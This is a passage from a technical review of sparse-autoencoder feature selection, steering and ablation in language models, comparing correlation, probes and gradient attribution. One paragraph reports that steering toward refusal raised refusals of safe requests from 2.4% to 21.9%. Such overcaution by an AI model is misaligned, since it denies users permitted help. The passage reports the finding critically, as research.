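In practice, features that correlate with a label often respond to something that merely accompanies it. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) took the 100 features with the highest Cohen's d between step-by-step reasoning and ordinary web text, then inserted a few of the tokens that most strongly activate each feature into text without reasoning. Depending on the model, layer and dataset, this significantly raised the activation of 45 to 90% of the features, although some of those increases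 were small. For 248 of the remaining features, a language model wrote counterexamples, such as text without reasoning that used phrases like "Let's break down". None of the 248 reliably tracked reasoning.

Ma and colleagues argue that sparsity makes such companions more likely. Suppose reasoning text always contains a cue such as "wait", which adds a component of length 1 in one fixed direction. The reasoning itself adds a component of similar length spread over 100 directions, so the value in each is around 0.1. If the sparsity penalty removes every value below 0.3, it keeps the cue but removes about 99.7% of the reasoning values. Real SAEs are more complicated, but the example shows why the feature that best separates two kinds of text may represent a single word.

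Careful filtering can remove some features that merely co-occur with the label. Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, looked for features that predict wrong answers to multiple-choice questions in two Gemma 3 models. They reworded the prompts and shuffled the answers, then discarded features that mainly followed the wording, the option letter or the topic. They also discarded features that were almost always active or active on too few prompts, which left 2,205 of the 81,304 candidates.

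They chose 55 of these for intervention, partly by whether each feature's direction pointed towards the right or the wrong answer. Editing the chosen features on the question or the options turned 0.189% of wrong answers into right ones, compared with 0.058% for random active features. At the last token of the prompt, editing the chosen features moved the model's preference less than editing random ones did. The chosen features therefore had some influence, but far too little to correct the model.

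### CorrSteer: correlation followed by a test

Cho and colleagues treat correlation as a way of proposing features and then check the proposals by intervening. Their paper, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, is the best evidence that the method can find useful features. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on up to 4,000 examples and mark each answer as a success or a failure. For harmful requests, success means refusing.
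2. Record each feature's highest activation on the tokens that the model generates, and correlate it with success.
3. Take the feature with the highest positive correlation at each layer.
4. Steer by adding each feature's direction, multiplied by its average activation on successful examples, from the last token of the prompt onwards.
5. In the pruned version, first steer with each feature alone on separate validation examples, and keep only those that improve on the unsteered model.

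The table shows the percentage of successes for Gemma-2-2B, averaged over five random seeds (three for school mathematics).

| Task | Unsteered | One feature per layer | Pruned set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 52.2 | 55.5 | 54.7 |
| Social bias, ambiguous questions (BBQ) | 59.5 | 62.1 | 66.0 |
| Refusing harmful requests (HarmBench) | 46.6 | 73.8 | 66.1 |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 3.8 | 3.7 | 3.8 |
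| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 54.4 | 40.3 | 53.1 |

The fine-tuned model scored 55.8% on the exam questions, about the same as the steered model. But 41% of the answers that fine-tuning changed went from right to wrong, compared with 21% of those that steering changed.

The validation step kept only 7 of the 25 features that correlation had proposed for Gemma on the bias test. For Llama 3.1 8B, it kept 24 of 31 on the ordinary exam questions but only 5 of 31 on a harder set. So even the most correlated feature at a layer often fails to help when steered alone.

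Two controls confirm that the choice of features matters. Shuffling the labels or choosing features at random reduced accuracy on the exam questions to about 29%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. But random features damage the model so badly that outperforming them is easy. Selecting features by mutual information, another statistic that uses only activations and labels, gave 55.0% accuracy, almost as high as selecting by correlation.

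Some of the gains from steering could also have come mostly from better-formatted answers. The unsteered model often failed to answer with one of the four option letters. Forcing it to choose a letter raised its accuracy to 55.4% without any steering, compared with 56.3% for the steered model on the same seed. Cho and colleagues reply that steering without the features for punctuation and formatting kept 89% of the gain, but the remaining features may have improved the format too.

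In a run with one seed, steering at the normal strength raised refusals of harmful requests from 46.4% to 60.4%, but it also raised refusals of safe requests from 2.4% to 21.9%. Cho and colleagues describe excessive refusal as low, which is inconsistent with these figures.

CorrSteer is also little help in choosing which features to switch off, because it adds features that correlate with success. When Cho and colleagues subtracted the features that correlate with failure at every layer, accuracy on unambiguous bias questions fell from 75.4% to 12.2%. Zero ablation of the same features might have reduced accuracy less, because it doesn't change features that are already inactive.

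### Accurate detectors that fail to control

Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, introduced the term "predict/control discrepancy" for the gap between detecting a behaviour and changing it, and gave an example of how it could arise. Suppose a layer copies information about the previous word into the current word's vector, using a different direction. Toxicity then has two directions in that vector, one for the current word and one for the previous word. A probe trained on harmless words that follow toxic text would learn the previous-word direction. If the model's next word depends mainly on the current-word direction, subtracting the direction the probe learned would have little effect on the output.

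In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma-2-2B questions about invented places and people, such as what the capital of Norlandia is. The model made up an answer about 70% of the time, although a probe on its activations separated invented from real entities with an AUC of 1. Steering with the difference between the average activations for invented and real entities made the model refuse less often. One SAE feature fired on 88% of the invented entities and none of the real ones, yet amplifying it by up to fifty times did not increase refusals.

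A direction that detects a behaviour can also control it. Galeone and colleagues studied whether the model wrapped its output in code formatting, and found a single direction that both detected the wrapping and removed it in every case. But they built that direction from the output weights for the competing tokens, and a direction built from activations was nearly at right angles to it.

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) had Qwen 2.5 7B look for emergencies in 400 patient descriptions. It missed 79 of the 144. A probe on its activations separated emergencies from routine cases with an AUC of 0.982, and the researchers used rank tests to find 3,695 SAE features associated with emergencies. Holding the top 20 features at their average activation on correctly detected emergencies corrected none of the 79 errors.

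That failure is weak evidence against rank tests. Basu and colleagues trained their own SAE on just those 400 descriptions, and about 1,455 features were active on each token, far more than in the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs. Editing random features had no effect either, so the edit may have been too small to work with any choice of features.

Their most successful direction supports the earlier point about labels. It was the difference between the model's average activations on emergencies it caught and on emergencies it missed, so the label was whether the model succeeded, not the patient's condition. At high strength, the direction corrected 19 of the 79 errors and undid 4 of the 65 correct detections. They did not test a random direction at that strength, but at half that strength one corrected 3 errors and undid 9 correct detections.

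*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) used one SAE to build two probes of almost equal accuracy. The probe for eagerness to use tools explained 79.2% of the variance in its label, and steering with it made the model use tools more. The probe for attitudes to risk explained 79.5%, but steering with it could only suppress behaviour, a difference that a researcher could not have predicted from accuracy alone.

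Other evidence is less direct. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) found that directions that detect values in Llama 3.1 8B are almost at right angles to directions that steer them. But the angle is a poor test, because Galeone and colleagues found similar angles for behaviours that they could and could not steer. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) found that logistic regression was best for detecting deception, while the difference between average activations was best for steering it. For sycophancy, a difference of averages was best for detection and a form of logistic regression was best for steering, so neither method is reliably the better way to steer.

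Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, tried to correct factual errors in seven models by steering, and corrected none. Their probes were only moderately accurate, with AUCs between 0.58 and 0.73, and steering can't supply a fact that the model never learned.

Most of these experiments added a direction to produce a behaviour. Galeone and colleagues also tried removal. When they ablated the 500 neurons at one layer that best distinguished invented entities from real ones, the model's behaviour didn't change. Removing the detection direction from the residual stream barely changed the model's prediction for "Norlandia".

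## Why a strong correlation does not fix a feature's causal effect

Guo and colleagues prove that the problem goes beyond the detectors in the last section that failed to control behaviour. A record of a model's activations and outputs usually doesn't determine what an edit will do, however strong the correlations in that record are. They also derive an exact formula for the gap between the effect that a correlation implies and the effect that a gradient predicts, and they compare both with the effects of actual edits to four language models.

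### Two models that agree on every prompt

Suppose two features always have equal activations. On three prompts the activations are (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), and the model's output is 0, 1 and 2. The model may be copying its output from the first feature's activation or from the second's. If it copies the first, raising that feature alone by 1 raises the output by 1. If it copies the second, the same edit has no effect on the output. No statistic calculated from these activations and outputs can distinguish the two cases, because both produce the same data.

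The proof generalises this example:

1. Prompts reveal the model's output only at the activations they produce. The differences between those activations cover a limited set of directions. In the example the set is a single diagonal line, because the two features only ever change together.
2. An edit can leave that set. Raising the first feature alone moves the activations off the diagonal.
3. Different response functions can then match all the data and disagree about the edit. A response function gives the output for any activations, including ones that no prompt produces.

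To build a second response function from the first, F, take a vector ζ at right angles to every direction in the set, and any recorded activation vector a. Then define

F′(x) = F(x) + ζ · (x − a)

For every recorded x, the difference x − a lies within the set, so the added term is zero and F′ equals F. But an edit u changes F′ by ζ · u more than it changes F. In the example, let F be the second feature's activation and let ζ be (1, −1). Then F′ is the first feature's activation, and the edit (1, 0) adds 1 to F′ and nothing to F. With ζ = (100, −100), the same edit changes F′ by 100, and with ζ = (−100, 100) it changes F′ by −100, so the same data are compatible with an effect of any size and either sign.

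The proof covers all the statistics in the last section, from correlations to probe coefficients. It also covers edits that vary between prompts, such as ablation, provided the average edit leaves the set.

This construction extends an argument against gradient-based explanations from *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020). In the paper's example, a bank's loan classifier gives gender a weight of 0.9 and income a weight of 0.1. The bank adds a third input, taxes paid, which is always 0.4 times income. It can then add 1,000 × (0.4 × income − taxes) to the score without changing any real applicant's result, because the added term is always zero. The weights become 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for taxes, so a gradient-based explanation now points to the applicant's finances and hides the discrimination.

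The two arguments rest on the same fact but matter to people with different aims. The model's slope in directions that ordinary inputs never take can mislead someone who wants to know what the model relies on with ordinary inputs, but someone about to ablate a feature needs that slope because the ablation will move the model's activations in those directions.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) confirms that such departures are common. Three popular methods, including replacing activations with an SAE's reconstruction, all moved the activations away from their natural distribution. The departure is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, but harmful if it activates pathways that are inactive on ordinary text, because the edit may then change the answer through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use.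 A gradient could predict that change correctly and still reveal little about how the model usually reaches its answer.

### What the proof assumes

The conclusion depends on which response functions we allow. Guo and colleagues require them to be smooth, and assume that adding any linear function to a possible response function gives another possible one. Even if we assumed that the slope changes slowly, correlation would still not determine the causal effect, because adding a linear function shifts the slope by a constant and does not affect how fast it changes.

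This assumption permits some functions that no language model could have, because the outputs are log-probabilities, which can't exceed zero, and a linear function grows without limit. The conclusion about slopes still holds, because a tiny ripple in the function can have any slope at the recorded activations while barely changing the output. But the limit at zero rules out the stronger conclusion that a large edit might raise the output by any amount.

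Natural prompts rarely differ in one feature alone, so it also matters how far a typical edit strays from the directions that the prompts cover. A group of n prompts covers at most n − 1 directions, so covering every direction at one token position in Gemma-2-2B would take at least 2,305 prompts. Guo and colleagues compare only prompts that share a task, an answer and a length, and their test groups contained at most eleven prompts, so each group covered at most ten directions. For the median feature, the part of a steering edit outside those directions was over 99.9% as long as the whole edit. For zero ablation, the figure was at least 99.4%, even though most features are off on most text.

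These percentages mainly reflect the size of the groups. Correlating features with a label over thousands of prompts covers many more directions. But a larger dataset would not fully solve the problem, because a curved function can match the output at every sampled point and still have a different slope at those points.

This argument doesn't apply to gradients, because a researcher with access to the model's weights isn't limited to records of its behaviour. One backward pass on a prompt gives the slope in every direction, including directions in which no prompt moves the activations. In the example with two features, the gradient is (1, 0) if the output equals the first feature and (0, 1) if it equals the second, so a single prompt is enough to distinguish the two cases. A gradient doesn't determine the effect of a large edit, since the slope may change along the way. *On the Non-Identifiability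 of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that different steering vectors can have nearly the same effect on the output, so a known effect doesn't identify a unique edit either.

### Where the probe and the gradient part ways

A correlation ranks features but doesn't predict how much an edit will change the output. To get a prediction, Guo and colleagues fit a linear probe for each feature. It is the least-squares line that predicts the log-probability of the answer from the component of the residual stream along the feature's direction at the final token. The slope of this line times the average edit is the change that the probe implies. They compare it with the attribution, which is the edit times the gradient, averaged over prompts. The difference is exactly

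probe's prediction − attribution = Stein residual + omitted-variable term − edit–gradient covariance

**The omitted-variable term** arises when something else changes along with the measured feature. Let H = (X, X), so that two features always have the same activation X, and let the output equal the second feature. In the data, the output rises by 1 whenever the first feature does, so a probe on the first feature predicts that raising it by 1 will raise the output by 1. The true effect is 0, because the edit leaves the second feature alone. The features change together by (1, 1) in the data, but the edit changes them by (1, 0). The term is the dot product of the difference, (0, 1), and the gradient, also (0, 1), which gives 1.

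This error is easy to make with SAEs because an SAE may split one concept across several features that fire together, and a model usually holds related information at many token positions. In the extreme case, a feature never fires at the final token, so ablating it changes nothing that the probe measures. The probe then predicts no effect, even if the feature strongly influences the answer from an earlier position.

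**The Stein residual** arises when the model's response is curved. Suppose a feature's activation is −1 on half the prompts and 1 on the other half, and the output is its cube. The probe's line passes through (−1, −1) and (1, 1), so its slope is 1, but the curve's slope at both points is 3. For an edit of +1, the probe predicts a change of 1 and the attribution is 3, so the residual is −2. The residual is named after the statistician Charles Stein, whose lemma implies that the regression slope equals the average gradient when activations follow a normal distribution. SAE features are zero most of the time, so their activations are far from normally distributed.

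**The edit–gradient covariance** arises when the size of the edit varies with the slope. Suppose the activation x is 0 on half the prompts and 2 on the other half, and the output is x²/4. The slope is 0 when x is 0 and 1 when x is 2. Zero ablation makes an average edit of −1, and the average slope is 0.5, so multiplying the averages gives an estimated effect of −0.5. But ablation changes only the prompts where x is 2 and the slope is 1, so the average of edit times slope is −1. The covariance is the difference between these two figures, −0.5. Steering makes this term zero because the edit is the same on every prompt.

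The table adds the actual average change to each example.

| Activations | Output | Edit | Probe's prediction | Attribution | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two equal features | the second feature | raise the first by 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 or 1 | x³ | raise x by 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 0 or 2 | x²/4 | set x to 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

In the last row, the attribution is twice the true effect. The probe is exactly right because its line runs from the activation with the feature on to the activation with it off, which is the change that ablation makes. The formula therefore explains why the two predictions differ, but experiments are needed to determine which one is closer to the truth.

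### Choosing candidates with FDFI

Guo and colleagues tested GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, each with an SAE on the residual stream at one layer. The eleven tasks included naming a country's capital, giving the opposite of a word, subtracting two-digit numbers and working out who received an object in a short story. They used 7,063 prompts to select features and 1,755 others to test them. They fitted the probes within groups of prompts that shared an answer and a length, because a probe fitted to a whole task mostly measures differences between answers.

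Most of the candidate features came from a statistic that accounts for correlations between features. *Flow-Disentangled Feature Importance* (Chen, Guo and Du) introduced it as FDFI, and Guo and colleagues used a simpler version. The underlying method, from *Disentangled Feature Importance* (Du, Roeder and Wasserman, 2025), converts correlated features into uncorrelated coordinates, measures how much each coordinate helps to predict the output, and divides that credit among the original features.

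Suppose two features have equal variances and a correlation of 0.6, and the output equals the second. FDFI gives the second feature 82% of the credit and the first 18%, although editing the first would not change the output. The first feature's share is valid because that feature carries information about the output, and Du and colleagues designed their scores to describe how predictive information is spread over correlated measurements. They recommend other measures for selecting features. So FDFI handles correlation more carefully than Pearson's r does, but it still measures predictive information rather than causal effect.

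### Predicting the effects of single edits

The table compares the probe with the gradient for the features that FDFI selected.

| | GPT-2 | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution as a share of the probe coefficient (median, steering) | 4.6% | 3.2% | 2.8% | 3.2% |
| Ablations whose sign the gradient predicted | 92% | 91% | 93% | 97% |
| Ablations whose sign the probe predicted | 21% | 22% | 17% | 35% |
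| Correlation of the gradient's predictions with the actual effects | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| Correlation of the probe's predictions with the actual effects | 0.24 | 0.20 | −0.05 | 0.42 |

The first row means that the typical probe overstated the effect of steering by a factor of 20 to 40. Noise in the probes can't account for this, because when Guo and colleagues simulated the results they would expect if the true coefficients equalled the attributions, the median share was between 6.7% and 22.6%. They also found the gap in three of the models when they ran a similar test with a second SAE at the same layer.

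The evidence that the probe and the gradient disagree about direction is weaker. They had opposite signs for 22 to 36% of the features, but noise alone could produce that much disagreement. Of the 141 cases where both were statistically distinguishable from zero, 27 had opposite signs.

An overstated coefficient need not spoil a ranking. If every coefficient were thirty times too large, the features would still be in the right order, and researchers who select by correlation use only the order. The sign predictions for zero ablation are more relevant to them, and the gradient did far better there. (The table leaves out ablations that had no effect.)

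The probe's success rate looks worse than guessing partly because a prediction of no change counts as wrong, and the probe predicts no change whenever a feature is inactive at the final token. In GPT-2 and the Gemma models, about 30 to 37% of the features had a noticeable attribution but a predicted change near zero, almost always for this reason. Guo and colleagues therefore also tried probes on each feature's average activation over all prompt positions. These probes almost never predicted zero, but their sign still disagreed with the attribution in about 16% of cases on Llama and in 34 to 54% on GPT-2 and the Gemma models, with the Gemma rates close to chance.

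Shan and Mueller record and ablate features at the same token, so features being inactive at the measured position should be much less of a problem in their experiment. Nonlinear responses and correlations between features could still affect their correlation set.

The edit–gradient covariance was large for ablation. Multiplying a feature's average activation by its average gradient gives an estimate of the ablation's effect, but adding the covariance reversed the sign of that estimate for 26% of the features in GPT-2, 17 to 18% in the Gemma models and 4% in Llama. Rarely active features are especially prone to this reversal, because their average activation is a poor guide to their activation on the few prompts where they fire. Multiplying activation by gradient on each prompt and then averaging is safer.

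### The "Turkish" example

The feature described earlier that suppressed the answer "Turkish" in Gemma-2-9B came from this study. FDFI ranked it 23rd of 39 candidates for the task, yet ablating it raised the answer's probability by about 0.05. Ablating the feature that FDFI ranked first raised it by only 0.004, even though that edit was four times as large. In standard deviations of the answer's log-probability across the task, the gradient predicted a change of 0.224 for the "Turkish" feature and 0.012 for the top-ranked one. The actual changes were 0.201 and 0.015.

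The pattern was the same but weaker on two other prompts, about the languages of Lebanon and Italy. Ablating the 23rd feature raised the right answer's probability by 0.014 and 0.007, while ablating the first changed it by about 0.0001 or less. None of these edits changed the model's preferred answer. Guo and colleagues' selection rule allowed only tasks where attribution had done better than FDFI, so the example illustrates the difference but is not evidence of how often it occurs.

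Adding up attributions also gave the wrong prediction on the Italian prompt. Guo and colleagues ablated ten features with high FDFI scores and, in a separate test, ten chosen by attribution. The summed gradient predictions were positive for both sets, so the probability of "Italian" should have risen, but it fell from 0.622 to 0.562 with the FDFI set and to 0.593 with the attribution set. The single-feature predictions on the same prompt had been accurate, so the error came from ablating many features at once.

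### Steering too far for the gradient

In a separate test, Guo and colleagues took the features with the largest probe coefficients and steered each one slightly in both directions. For all 380 combinations of feature and task, the attribution was closer than the coefficient to the actual rate of change, and the coefficients were typically 130 to 400 times too large. The agreement with attribution is to be expected, because the edits changed the answer's probability by less than a tenth of a percent, and for such a small edit the rate of change is almost the gradient by definition. The test confirms that the calculation is correct and that the coefficients are badly wrong, but it doesn't show how well attribution predicts the effects of the larger edits that useful steering requires.

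They therefore tried adding larger amounts to the features that FDFI had selected. When the added amount equalled a feature's highest observed activation, the attribution was wrong by more than half its own size for 4 to 24% of the features, depending on the model. At five times that amount, the share rose to 65 to 74%, but the attribution was still closer to the actual effect than the probe coefficient was for at least 95% of the features.

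Attribution's ranking also got worse as the edits got stronger. There were 28 combinations of model and task with at least two candidates. With a small edit, the top-ranked feature by attribution had the largest response per unit of steering in all 28, compared with 4 for FDFI, 2 for the probe coefficient and about 3 expected by chance. Attribution's top choice was the best in 16 combinations at the highest observed activation, but in only 5 at five times that strength, hardly better than chance. Gradient attribution is thus a good guide to moderate edits but a poor way to find the best feature for very strong steering.

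Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace errors of this kind to the layers after the edit. For an edit δ, a more accurate estimate is

effect ≈ δ · g + ½ δᵀHδ

Here g is the gradient and H, which is unrelated to the activations in the earlier example, is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes. The second term is a correction to the gradient's estimate, and it grows with the square of the edit's size. Steering five times as hard makes the estimate five times as large and the correction 25 times as large. When the correction is as large as the estimate, the estimate may have the wrong sign. Zhang and Wang use the ratio of the two as a warning, and calculating the correction takes one more backward pass.

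They found that the curvature of the whole network's response was 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature at the edited neuron and almost unrelated to it, so correcting for the neuron's own curvature made the estimates worse. For large edits, they split the correction into several steps, which reduced the error by up to 82% in Llama 3.1 8B. They left SAE features for later work. A single correction would not have repaired the estimates in Guo and colleagues' steering test, because averaging the response over both directions already cancels the second-order term. The errors in that test must come from higher-order changes in the slope.

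### Ablating whole sets of features

In the experiment closest to practice, Guo and colleagues compared six methods of choosing a set of features to ablate. For each task, they selected up to ten features by each method, zeroed them together on prompts not used for the selection, and measured the absolute average change in the answer's log-probability. They selected features for FDFI using the larger set of prompts, and for the other methods using four fifths of the test prompts at a time. The table gives this change, measured in standard deviations and averaged over the tasks for each model.

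| Selection method | GPT-2 | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 0.47 | 0.51 | 2.17 | 0.31 |
| FDFI | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.10 |
| Difference in averages | 0.14 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.07 |
| Rank test | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Correlation | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Probe coefficient | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

Removing the features chosen by attribution had a larger effect than removing those chosen by correlation in all 28 combinations of model and task, by a factor of about 2.5 on Llama and 16 on Gemma-2-9B. The same was true when attribution was compared with the rank test and the probe coefficient. Part of the advantage could come from attribution choosing more active features, since removing those makes a larger edit. But attribution still beat all three methods on every model after Guo and colleagues divided each effect by the size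 of the edit.

Gemma-2-2B is the exception, because there the FDFI set had an effect about 40% larger than the attribution set, and the difference in averages did as well as attribution. Across all four models, attribution beat FDFI in 23 of the 28 combinations, but its average advantage of 0.49 has a 95% interval from −0.18 to 1.44 when the choice of tasks is taken into account. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that attribution is better than FDFI in general.

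Guo and colleagues don't explain the exception. FDFI had more prompts to learn from, which may have helped. The gradient's predictions for single ablations were also less accurate on the Gemma models than on the other two, although attribution did very well on Gemma-2-9B. The result does show that a statistic that uses no gradients can sometimes find a set of features with a large effect. This is consistent with the proof, which shows that such evidence doesn't determine the effect but doesn't rule out that it can be a useful clue.

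A more basic objection is that the experiment scored every set by its absolute effect, and the attribution set was the one with the largest absolute sum of estimated effects. Attribution was therefore bound to do well if the gradient estimates were at all accurate. The result shows that the estimates were accurate enough to carry over to new prompts and to sets of ten features, which was not guaranteed, but it doesn't show that attribution picks better features to remove.

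The measure also does not distinguish increases from decreases. On the Turkish prompt, ablating the attribution set raised the probability of the right answer from 0.349 to 0.457. Someone trying to suppress that answer would have made it more likely, but the edit would still count as a large effect. The measure also leaves out anything else the edit changed. Guo and colleagues accept that whether a larger effect makes a better intervention depends on the goal.

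The objection weakens the case for attribution more than it helps correlation. An ablation that hardly changes the output can't remove a behaviour, so a feature set must have at least some effect, and the correlation sets often had very little. A study with a more practical measure supports the same conclusion. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) found that only about 12% of the features most aligned with a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B also ranked highly by gradient. Ablating 16 of these shared features flipped 13% of the model's true-or-false answers, compared with 6% for 16 features that ranked highly only on the probe.

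Guo and colleagues' attribution sets also differ from Shan and Mueller's, because maximising the absolute sum favours features that all push the answer in the same direction. Shan and Mueller's set can include features that push in opposite directions, so the large effects that Guo and colleagues measured may not carry over to it.

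## Input features, output features and the choice of what to ablate

Shan and Mueller compare attribution with correlation partly to learn which kind of feature is the better target. Arad and colleagues call a feature an input feature if it mainly captures patterns in the text the model reads, and an output feature if it mainly influences which tokens the model produces. They found that output features are much better for steering. Applying that finding to the choice between attribution and correlation requires two doubtful assumptions: that attribution finds output features while correlation finds input features, and that the features that steer well are also the ones worth ablating.

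### The logit lens and the two scores

Arad and colleagues give each feature an input score and an output score, and both rely on the logit lens, a shortcut for guessing which tokens a direction stands for. After its last layer, a model rescales the residual stream vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which turns it into one logit per token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies these final steps to a vector from an earlier layer and skips everything in between. Applied to the direction dᵢ that feature i writes into the model, it gives

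ℓᵢ = the 20 tokens with the largest values in Wᵀ LN(dᵢ)

where W is the unembedding matrix and LN is the final rescaling. For one feature at layer 8, the list begins with variants of "primary". For another at layer 22, it begins with variants of "hair".

The input score is the share of a feature's strongest activations that fall on tokens from its own list. Arad and colleagues take 20 to 100 sentences in which the feature fires strongly and note the token with the highest activation in each:

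input score = (number of these tokens that are in ℓᵢ) / (number of these tokens)

If 82 out of 100 such tokens are variants of "primary" and the list contains those variants, the score is 0.82.

The output score requires an intervention:

1. Give the model a neutral prompt, "In my experience,".
2. Raise the feature's activation by ten times the activation of the most active feature at that layer.
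3. Find the token from ℓᵢ that now ranks highest in the model's prediction, and record its rank r and probability p.
4. Calculate P = (1 − r/V) × p, where V is the size of the vocabulary, and subtract the value of P without the edit.

In practice, the rank barely affects the score. Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, and a token with a probability of 0.1 can't rank lower than tenth, so its factor in brackets is at least 0.9999. On a neutral prompt, the value without the edit is close to zero. The output score is therefore roughly the probability that the steered model gives to the best token on the feature's list.

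Each output score took Arad and colleagues about six seconds on one graphics card. At that speed, scoring all 16,000 features of one layer would take more than a day, whereas gradient attribution scores them all with a few backward passes per prompt.

### From detecting words to producing them

Arad and colleagues randomly sampled 100 features from every layer of two models, for a total of 2,600 from Gemma-2-2B and 4,200 from Gemma-2-9B. In the first half of each model, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Features in between scored low on both, and very few features in any layer scored high on both.

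The "primary" feature has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. When Arad and colleagues steered with it after the words "She saw a", the concept did not appear in the text at low or medium strength. At high strength, the model repeated "school", as if the preceding word had been "primary". The "hair" feature has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. At the best strength, the model continued the sentence with a girl in the crowd, "her hair a mess, but her hair was hers".

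An input feature can still change the model's output. The "primary" feature made "school" far more likely, but its output score is tiny because the score includes only the tokens on the feature's list, and "school" is evidently not one of them. Similarly, a feature that detects "nurse" and thereby raises the probability of "Female" could count as an input feature, even though someone removing a stereotype needs to find it.

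The input score has a similar gap. It is high only if a feature fires on the tokens its direction resembles, so a feature that fires only on "cat" and promotes "cute" would score zero, however reliably it detected cats. Such features are common. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent describe what activates each of 250 features in Gemma-2-2B, and what each one promotes when amplified in text where it already fires. Both descriptions passed the researchers' tests for 215 features, and the two meanings differed in 70.7% of these. Most of the differing pairs were related. For example, one feature responds to tourism and promotes "Malibu" and "Kauai". A few had no visible connection, such as a feature that responds to "progress" and promotes British forms like "whilst". The exact percentage is uncertain, since two researchers who sorted a sample of 40 features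 agreed on only 70% of them. But a low input score is clearly weak evidence that a feature detects nothing in the text.

The logit lens itself may also account for part of the change from early to late layers. Liu and colleagues observe that in shallow layers it often returns the tokens that activate the feature, while in deep layers it comes closer to the feature's actual effect. Arad and colleagues respond to the concern that the lens is unreadable in early layers by pointing out that many early features have coherent token lists. But a list can be coherent without describing what the feature does to the output.

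Some features in early layers change the output in ways that a list of tokens would not capture. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) steered Gemma 3 4B while it played characters such as a janitor or a dog. Four features at layer 9 of 34 made the model drop the character and comment, as an AI assistant, on how it would play the part. The effect appeared only when the steering covered at least part of the user's message, so a test that edits only the end of a prompt could miss it.

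The few features that score high on both measures, which Arad and colleagues call hybrid features, are less useful for steering than their output scores suggest. One at layer 18, whose list begins with "contact", has an input score of 0.87 and an output score of 0.22. Steering with it produced text full of the word "lenses". Steering with another, for "have", produced "been". Arad and colleagues checked this pattern with pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict. Features with input scores of at least 0.1 tended to produce words that commonly accompany their top token, whatever their output score. Like the "primary" feature, these hybrids probably signal that a word has just appeared, and the model continues from it. But "lenses" happened to be on the "contact" feature's list, so it counted towards the output score.

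### Filtering features by output score

To test whether the output score predicts good steering, Arad and colleagues steered with each feature on 50 sentence openings and counted how many tokens from that feature's list appeared in the next 20 tokens. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 per text for all features and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with output scores of at least 0.9. Choosing only features from later layers raised the average to about 0.8, so the output score adds information beyond layer depth. But the test is partly circular because the output score and the measure of success are both based on tokens from the same list.

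AxBench, a public benchmark for steering, avoids this problem. It pairs concepts with SAE features, and a language model rates each steered text from 0 to 2 on whether it includes the concept, is fluent and follows the instruction. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. On the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B, keeping only features with output scores of at least 0.1 raised the mean score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20, and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. Arad and colleagues describe the layer 20 gain as nearly threefold because they compare 0.546 with the 0.191 that AxBench had reported for SAE features at that layer. Compared with their own unfiltered run, the gain is a little less than twofold. LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights, had scored 0.602 at layer 20, and prompting the model had scored 1.075.

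These comparisons make the filter look somewhat better than it is. Rejecting a feature also drops the concept paired with it, so 0.546 is an average over only the remaining concepts, while the figures for LoRA and prompting cover all of them. The result shows that the output score can identify features that steer well, but this is less useful to someone who needs to change one particular behaviour and can't switch to an easier one.

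### Other ways of choosing features to steer

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, proposed a selection rule that needs neither the logit lens nor a concept. They amplify a feature and measure how much the model's confidence in its next token changes. With p₁ to pₖ for the k highest probabilities,

C = −(1/k) × (log p₁ + … + log pₖ)

change in token confidence = C with the feature amplified − C without

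They favour the features with the largest change in either direction. Suppose k is 2 and amplifying a feature moves the top two probabilities from 0.50 and 0.25 to 0.90 and 0.05. C rises from 1.04 to 1.55, a change of 0.51. (Wang and colleagues interpret a rise as a flatter prediction, but here the prediction has become sharper. The slip doesn't affect their selection, which ignores the sign.)

They trained 90 SAEs on three models and scored the selected features with AxBench's method.

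| Selection | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Change in token confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

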